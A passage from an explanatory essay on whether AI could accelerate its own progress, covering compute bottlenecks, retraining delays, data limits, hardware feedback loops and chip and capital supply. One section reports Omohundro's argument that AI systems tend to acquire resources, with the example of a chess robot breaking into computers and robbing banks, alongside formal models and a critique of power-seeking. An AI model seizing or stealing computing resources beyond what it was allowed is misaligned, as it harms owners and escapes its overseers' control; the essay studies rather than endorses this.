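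The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute at every company. A different fraction wouldn't affect the estimates if it was constant, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong. The frontier-experiments estimate is especially sensitive to this because the assumption holds the number of such experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit of the frontier-experiments version is weak evidence for it. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, research other than final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs, far above the assumed one-third.

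The raw-compute estimate of σ also depends on how the cost of compute is calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 that is decisive in their theory. The difference may not matter much in practice, because with equal weights and σ = 0.89, extra labour could still raise output up to about 270-fold.

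### Davidson's replies

Davidson and his co-authors accept that fixed compute would slow progress, but they give several reasons why progress might still accelerate. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as making AI labour more plentiful. In Eth and Davidson's example, if an improvement lets researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size.

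More efficient software can remove the bottleneck if it increases the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run by the same proportion. Doubling both doubles research effort, whatever the value of σ, so the condition for explosive progress in Whitfill and Wu's equation becomes φ + λ > 1.

Improving the next model through AI research without more hardware doesn't work if useful experiments need nearly as much compute as the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments a laboratory can run, because the largest model benefits from the same improvements. A laboratory could temporarily stop making its largest model more capable and use the gains to run experiments with less compute. That would allow more research but delay a better model.

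Eth and Davidson also suggest running small experiments and extrapolating. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This is good evidence that extrapolation works for properties that change smoothly with size, but researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion from small models about methods whose advantage changes with scale.

Abundant AI labour could also make better use of the available compute by finding bugs before an experiment starts, choosing more informative experiments and stopping failed ones early. If half of a laboratory's experimental compute is wasted, eliminating the waste would double the number of useful experiments, but only once. Researchers could also concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, which take less compute than training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved in this way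 without changing its language model, though nobody knows how far such gains could go.

Davidson and Houlden add that more compute hasn't let researchers run more experiments at the size of the largest models, because those models have grown too. Software still improved, which suggests that progress doesn't require a growing number of full-size experiments, but it doesn't show that researchers could do without new scales of hardware.

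Davidson and Houlden's simulations assume σ = 1. Replacing each researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast gives 900 times the labour. In their formula, the extra speed makes software progress about 5.5 times as fast and the extra AIs multiply that by 2.8, for a total of about 15. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, progress could be at most twice as fast. They use a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8, partly because they expect earlier AI systems to have made some of the easy gains already.

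Some of the evidence comes from interviews in which AI researchers said that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights on compute and labour, the slowdown would be 82%. The answers fit σ = 0.5 only if the weight on compute is about 7%, in which case unlimited labour would raise output about 13-fold. The researchers were guessing about a situation they haven't experienced, but if their answers are even roughly right, the compute bottleneck allows a large initial speed-up.

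### Training each model from scratch

A new algorithm may not help until a laboratory has trained a new model with it. If every training run takes three months, laboratories can't produce a new generation every week. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation where Davidson works, estimates the delay in two ways.

The simpler estimate assumes that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the overall pace, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to make an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling, retraining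 raises this to two, a much larger proportional increase.

The figure of five is uncertain. The median values in Davidson and Houlden's later model imply about 20 doublings, partly because the model assumes strongly diminishing returns to extra parallel labour. Acceleration would be slow in that case, but training time would contribute little to the delay, since retraining would raise the number only to about 21. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, their main probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

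The other estimate uses a spreadsheet that starts when AI first becomes able to do all AI research. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the AI. As the algorithms improve, each training operation adds more to the AI's ability, and the more productive AI then improves the algorithms faster. For comparison, another version puts all the compute into research and applies every improvement immediately. The table gives the number of months before the modeled capability becomes infinite.

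| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process about twice as long if the first run takes 30 days, and about three times as long if it takes 100. These delays are longer than in the simpler estimate because, in the spreadsheet, progress suddenly becomes about ten times as fast as today while training runs are still long. If AI takes over research gradually, laboratories can shorten their runs along the way.

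In both estimates, retraining delays acceleration without preventing it. This result depends on whether laboratories can use efficiency gains to shorten training. If a training run has a minimum duration because its steps must happen in sequence, each generation takes at least that long. Some improvements, such as better tools and more efficient ways to run a model, don't require retraining and could continue in the meantime.

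### Improvements that appear only at larger scale

A more serious problem for software progress on fixed hardware is that algorithms may have improved mainly because researchers kept moving to larger models. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that efficiency in the first stage of training has multiplied by 1.5 a year at small scale and by 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times for small models and 98 times for the largest.

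Suppose a new algorithm saves no compute on a run of 10²⁰ operations, half on a run of 10²³, and three-quarters on a run of 10²⁶. A laboratory that moves from the smallest run to the largest will measure a fourfold gain in efficiency and credit the algorithm, but it couldn't have had the gain without the extra hardware. If the laboratory then stays at 10²⁶, it keeps the fourfold gain but misses any further savings the algorithm would have provided at 10²⁹.

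A laboratory with fixed hardware could still improve faster than small models have, because it would be working at the largest scale it had reached, where researchers may not have found all the useful algorithms. But the estimates suggest that past progress is a poor guide to how fast the laboratory would find them.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which according to the article could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Halving Davidson and Houlden's median gives 0.6. But they had already lowered their estimate from 3 to 1.7 to account for fixed hardware scale. Replacing that reduction with a halving, and keeping their later adjustment proportional, gives about 1.05. The slowdown could therefore prevent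 acceleration or leave r close to Davidson and Houlden's estimate, depending on how much of the slowdown they have already counted.

### Data

The same Forethought article is mainly about whether AI would run out of useful training data, in terms of quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity seems the least serious problem for a software intelligence explosion, because more efficient algorithms need less data to reach the same level of performance, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

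Improving the quality of training data is harder. Developers now do this by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into exercises, all of which draw on skills that people already have. To surpass the best human work, AI would have to produce better examples than any it had seen. It could do this by thinking for a long time about each example, or by attempting problems whose answers a program can check, but both take more compute than collecting existing work.

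Training data contains little about new ideas in AI research. Current models understand the transformer, the standard design for language models, partly because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, the next model won't have a similar amount of writing to learn from. One paper won't be enough, because today's models need many more examples than a person does. An AI might therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Its developers could have it write varied examples of the new method or give it a more efficient way to learn, but both take work.

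Forethought argues that these problems would slow each step by a similar proportion, so acceleration could continue. For example, if successive steps would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months, making each one 50% longer gives 15, 12 and 9.6 months. This reasoning holds if the slowdown factor stays at 1.5. If the factor grows by more than 25% from one step to the next, the steps in this example get longer instead of shorter. That could happen if creating or checking data beyond human ability becomes increasingly difficult. Forethought argues that it won't, but offers no measurement.

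Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data might delay the point at which AI can do all AI research. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers decide what to try. Forethought expects that once AI has improved itself in a data centre, it will develop a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. It then expects AI to collect the data for most other jobs within a few months, which depends on finding such a method first.

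### Is the present feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI already speeds up research enough to sustain acceleration without more people or hardware. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and extra research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three terms, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1:

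return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

One estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both been tripling each year, so the return is about 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability by an estimated 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

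With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, just to keep the pace constant. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised research effort by about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points raises research effort by only about half. On these figures, the feedback speeds up research but would fade if the number of people and the amount of hardware stopped increasing.

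The 15% threshold is uncertain. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the current 9%. If efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. It would also rise if research inputs have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The 9% is based partly on people's estimates of their own productivity, which can be far too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but has been getting stronger and may pass the threshold soon.

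Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that acceleration lasted. Speeding up one part of training leaves the rest as the bottleneck, as with writing and reviewing code at Anthropic. If AI made half of the training computation 100 times as efficient, overall efficiency wouldn't quite double, and further gains in that half would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results it can easily check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. They call the resulting bursts of progress "growth spurts".

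Progress may also be narrow. AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as fast at medicine or management. The successor would then be better at AI research, but perhaps not at much else.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Spending records can't show what would happen if a laboratory suddenly had far more researchers and the same number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories find out by randomly giving some research teams more labour and others more compute. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Using AI agents for the extra labour would cost less than hiring people, and it would test AI labour, which is the kind the argument is about.

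A large difference in labour would make the result easier to interpret. With equal weights, ten times as much labour raises output 3.2-fold if σ = 1 and 4.3-fold if σ = 2, and these gains could be hard to tell apart. With 100 times as much labour, the predicted gains are 2-fold for σ = 0.5, 10-fold for σ = 1 and 30-fold for σ = 2. A separate group of teams should get more compute, because the experiment also has to measure the weights.

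To test the frontier-experiments version, the laboratory could give some teams the same labour and compute as the others but require their improvements to work on models ten times as large. If these teams make much less progress, full-size experiments are the scarce input. If they do almost as well by extrapolating from small models, Davidson's reply is correct, at least for that range of sizes. The laboratory should judge every team's improvements on new, large training runs, so that methods that help only small models don't count as progress.

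Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper but weaker alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show only what managers believe, and managers have no more experience than anyone else with a laboratory that has 100 times as many researchers.

A trial lasting a few months could estimate σ, but r takes longer to measure because it depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Researchers would have to keep a group's hardware fixed while its software doubled several times, and record whether each doubling was faster than the last. At Eth and Davidson's estimate of six months per doubling, three doublings would take a year and a half.

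## Can a system obtain the extra hardware, and how fast?

Premise 3 of the overhead argument is that a system can use only what it has. This is false of a laboratory that rents its processors, but somebody has to make a chip before anyone can rent it. A developer that runs short of hardware can buy more with earnings or investors' money, design chips that do more work, or pay for new chip factories and power plants. Renting a spare processor takes minutes, while building a factory for advanced chips takes years.

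### Earning the price of a successor

The imaginary successor in the copies calculation needs 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days, or 348 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $700 million. One copy of the existing model uses a quarter of a chip, which costs 50 cents an hour. If customers pay $1.50 an hour for its work (a little over $8 per million tokens), the copy makes a profit of $1 an hour.

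At that rate, one copy would need about 79,000 years to earn enough to pay for the training run, but 580,000 copies would need 50 days. If developing the successor costs ten times as much as the final run, the 580,000 copies would need about 500 days. An investor can remove this wait by paying in advance, usually in return for a share of later profits.

This assumes that customers want all that work at that price, and that the owner of the copies spends the profit on a successor. It also assumes that someone has another 145,000 chips to rent out, because the copies are using the laboratory's own. One laboratory can get around a shortage by outbidding its competitors. If every laboratory tries this at once, they only raise the rent on existing chips until factories make more.

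### A reason to acquire resources

An AI system might also try to get hardware for itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the reasoning:

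1. Most goals require physical resources and computing power.
2. A system can usually achieve its goal better if it has more of them.
3. A system that always does what best serves its goal will therefore try to get more resources, even if the goal itself has nothing to do with them.

His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It needs computing power to run its program and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to act quickly, because getting resources sooner gives it more time to use them and prevents others from taking them first. It could also get resources through trade.

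Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) modeled this mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, an agent acts in a universe of separate regions, some of which it doesn't care about. Extra resources never harm the agent, because they only add to the actions it can choose from. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that uses some resources for a while but eventually returns at least as much as it used, such as building solar panels. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent loses nothing by carrying out such a plan in a region it doesn't care about, as long as the plan uses only the agent's spare resources.

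An agent may have a good reason to carry out a plan but not enough resources to start it. Suppose a solar panel takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours to make and generates 2 a day. It generates as much energy as it took to make in 500 days, but an agent with only 600 kilowatt-hours to spare has to save or borrow the other 400 first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this gap when they describe what a powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it".

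The philosopher David Thorstad also questions the reason in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Even if something is useful for many goals, most agents might not do whatever it takes to get it, because they can have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seize power over humanity, which requires a much stronger motive than wanting more chips, since a system could still rent those legally.

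The people who run AI laboratories want a better model to sell and can sign contracts for chips, so they may build a larger successor whatever the existing model's goals, even if it has no drive to acquire resources. To obtain the hardware itself, a model needs money, permission or a way to steal computing power, however strong its drive.

### When reinvestment pays for itself

Steve Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses a parable to mock the idea that growth must feed itself if better AI earns more money and the money pays for better AI. In the parable, a small manufacturer spends an inheritance on hiring engineers, who find cheaper ways to make its products. Profits rise, so the owner hires more engineers, and the cycle continues until the company makes everything on Earth and sets up colonies on other planets.

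No real company has done this, because a dollar spent on research may return less than a dollar. In Newman's example, a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost.

If the process lasts ten years before it becomes obsolete, the company gets back $3 million, or 60 cents for each dollar spent. If it spends it all on more research with the same return, each round of spending is smaller than the last, and total spending never exceeds $12.5 million. If the process had been 6% more efficient, the company would have got back $6 million, or $1.20 per dollar, and could have spent more each round.

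The table shows the research budget in millions of dollars. In the last column, the return starts at $1.20 per dollar but falls by a tenth each round as improvements become harder to find.

| Round | Return of $0.60 | Return of $1.20 | Return of $1.20, falling by a tenth each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
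| 6 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 4.3 |

Newman expects AI to follow the pattern in the last column, perhaps several times, with each burst of growth followed by a slowdown. The second and third columns are the same for the first two rounds, so early growth is weak evidence that growth will continue.

The return also depends on the size of the business. With the same 3% improvement, a company that spends $100 million a year on manufacturing would save $3 million a year and recover the $5 million in 20 months. AI developers run their models on a very large scale, so even small improvements can pay for themselves quickly. But a company can stop growing because it runs out of customers or because a government breaks it up, even if its research is still profitable.

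Newman cites an estimate that staff account for 18% of the cost of training a leading model. If AI did all their work for free, the developer could use their salaries to buy about 22% more hardware. In Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, staff and all other non-computing costs made up 30% of spending, and spending that on hardware instead would buy about 43% more. Both are far less than the 400% increase needed for a successor that uses five times the hardware.

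### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers two feedback loops in which AI helps to make hardware, in addition to the one in software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that companies such as Nvidia and ASML do now, so that existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

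The estimates below measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Forethought calls its odds and limits very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 65% | 10⁶-fold |
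| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% | 10⁵-fold |

As with software, a loop accelerates if its return is above one. In chip technology, each doubling of research on computing hardware has produced roughly five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. That research included equipment and experiments as well as thinking, so the return on thinking alone would be lower. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is a return of one, so any improvement in the robots' design brings it above one. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

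The limits come from physics and from comparison with the brain. Forethought expects the present type of chip technology to improve about 100-fold. The full million-fold improvement would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use to erase a bit. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold if it could use all the Sun's energy output.

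The loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest and the hardest to automate. The 80% estimate for it depends on robots that can make every machine a chip factory needs, which nobody has built yet. This is the same closure problem as in the lunar factory, but with far more kinds of parts.

The delays might get shorter. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total amount of brain, in days. So nature can copy one kind of computing hardware very quickly, but a fly's brain can't run any program it's given, and general-purpose chips may take much longer to copy.

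The order of events also matters. In one of Forethought's scenarios, better software makes AI about 1,000 times as effective and then stalls, and progress resumes slowly as industry expands. In another, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chip factories much faster. In the most gradual scenario, AI progress accelerates only once all three loops are running, and at first progress is no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024.

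### What it takes to make more chips

A factory for the most advanced chips costs roughly $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Much of the money goes into equipment, including machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

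ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). The company planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Together, the two increases would make its capacity 1.69 times as large in two years. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that this still wouldn't fully meet demand in either year and that ASML was looking for ways to add more in 2028. Some customers already want to order machines for 2030.

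The number of EUV machines in use grows more slowly than ASML's annual output. For example, if chip factories have 360 machines and ASML raises its annual output from 60 to 78, its output grows by 30%, but the total grows by only 22%, to 438. Upgrades that let existing machines process more silicon can increase capacity further.

The largest AI clusters, groups of chips that can work together on one training run, have grown much faster than that because chips have improved and the clusters have taken a growing share of them. Suppose lithography capacity grows by 25% a year and the computing power from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories print chips, grows by 35%. The total computing power of the chips produced each year then grows about 1.7-fold a year. For the largest cluster to grow 2.5-fold a year, its share of the world's advanced wafers has to rise by 48% a year. If its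 share starts at 1% and competition from other buyers limits it to 10%, this can last just under six years. After that, the cluster can grow only as fast as chip production and chip technology allow.

Better AI could help design a factory and train its workers, but it can't speed up some of the work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers improve the yield, the share of chips that work, by running real wafers, finding out what went wrong and trying again.

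Suppose a new process needs eight rounds of testing, each with three months of production and one month of analysis, for a total of 32 months. If AI did the analysis instantly, the job would still take 24 months. If AI could also choose better tests, so that four rounds were enough, it would take 12. Simulation could shorten the job further, but only if it predicted defects accurately enough to replace some of the real wafers.

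AI processors also need memory chips, and more factories for one don't make up for a shortage of the other. If there are enough processors for a million units but enough memory for only 700,000, 300,000 of those units can't be finished until more memory is available. Memory makers are expanding quickly. They provided 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, and Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales to them to rise by about 75% in 2026. New memory factories take years to build too, so these orders will do little to help a laboratory that needs memory now.

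### A successor that needs five times the compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the computing power of the largest AI clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year. If each successor needs a cluster five times as powerful as the last, the time between generations is

log 5 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 1.8 years

The maker of the next model never starts with enough hardware, but it gets enough by waiting. The growth version of the overhead argument therefore implies only a delay, whose length depends on how quickly clusters grow.

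| Growth of the largest cluster per year | Years per generation | Generations in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.7-fold | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 5-fold | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 0.7 | 14 |

The growth rate may change. If each generation of AI helps industry enough to make the next wait 20% shorter, the first four generations take 5.2 years instead of 7. If shortages make each wait 20% longer, they take 9.4 years. If the waits kept shrinking by 20%, an infinite number of generations would fit into 8.8 years, which is impossible. The waits would stop shrinking when they reached the time it takes to build whatever new factories or power plants each generation needs, if not sooner.

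Growth in computing power may also stop. Suppose clusters can become at most 100 times as powerful as today's. Training the first two successors in 100 days each takes clusters 5 and 25 times as powerful as today's, which is within the limit. The third would need a cluster 125 times as powerful, but training depends mostly on the total amount of computation, so the laboratory can run the largest cluster for 125 days instead. The fourth would take 625 days and the fifth more than eight years, unless better algorithms reduce the work.

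Money and electricity are likely to become a problem earlier. The next table starts with a $10 billion cluster that uses 0.3 gigawatts. It assumes that clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, and that computing per dollar and per kilowatt-hour each rise 35% a year.

| Successor | Computing power | Years from the start | Cost of the cluster | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 1 | 0 | $10 billion | 0.3 gigawatts |
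| 1st | 5 | 1.8 | $30 billion | 0.9 gigawatts |
| 2nd | 25 | 3.5 | $87 billion | 2.6 gigawatts |
| 3rd | 125 | 5.3 | $260 billion | 7.7 gigawatts |
| 4th | 625 | 7.0 | $760 billion | 23 gigawatts |

For comparison, OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts. The fourth successor's cluster would use as much electricity as about 23 large nuclear reactors generate. A laboratory could spread the work over several sites to avoid overloading one local grid, but someone would still have to build the power plants.

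### Who pays, and who can refuse

In the example, the cost of the largest cluster rises by about 85% a year, and actual spending has recently grown at almost the same rate. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies planned total capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, slightly less than the fourth successor's cluster would cost. Microsoft had lowered its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, a delay that money alone couldn't fix.

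The companies have large revenues to draw on. Seven technology companies, including these four, made about $142 billion in profit on revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, puts Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue at $46 billion, up 39%. Cloud revenue includes much besides AI, so it is only a rough guide to AI revenue.

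Spending is growing faster than the money that comes in. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four companies and finds that they spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. The others used savings or raised money, and in the first nine months of 2026 the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds. The investment may still be profitable, because a data centre built this year can earn money for years, but for now the growth depends on people willing to wait for a return.

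Some investors are getting impatient. The four largest companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. Customers seem more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

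Bank of America estimates that the big data centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about 60% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, though the bank may be counting different companies. If spending on the largest cluster also grew by 60% a year and a dollar still bought 35% more computing each year, the cluster would grow about 2.2-fold a year, and a generation would take 2.1 years instead of 1.8. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, more than the third successor's cluster costs in the example. If investors refused to provide such sums, each generation would take much longer.

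Suppliers can't meet every order, so they influence which laboratory gets its hardware first. Governments can delay the buildout by refusing permits for power plants or restricting trade, and speed it up with subsidies. They have more influence when more of the hardware has to be new. Forethought expects that if better software were enough, progress would depend mainly on the United States, where most AI chips are. If progress also required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have influence, and if it required many more factories, China and the Gulf states might too. Taiwan and South Korea already account for 63% of ASML's equipment sales, and the United States for 13%.

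American export rules forbid companies to sell the most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms, but according to LaC News24, they don't stop those firms from using the same chips remotely. A Chinese developer that can't buy the hardware for its next model may therefore still be able to rent it.
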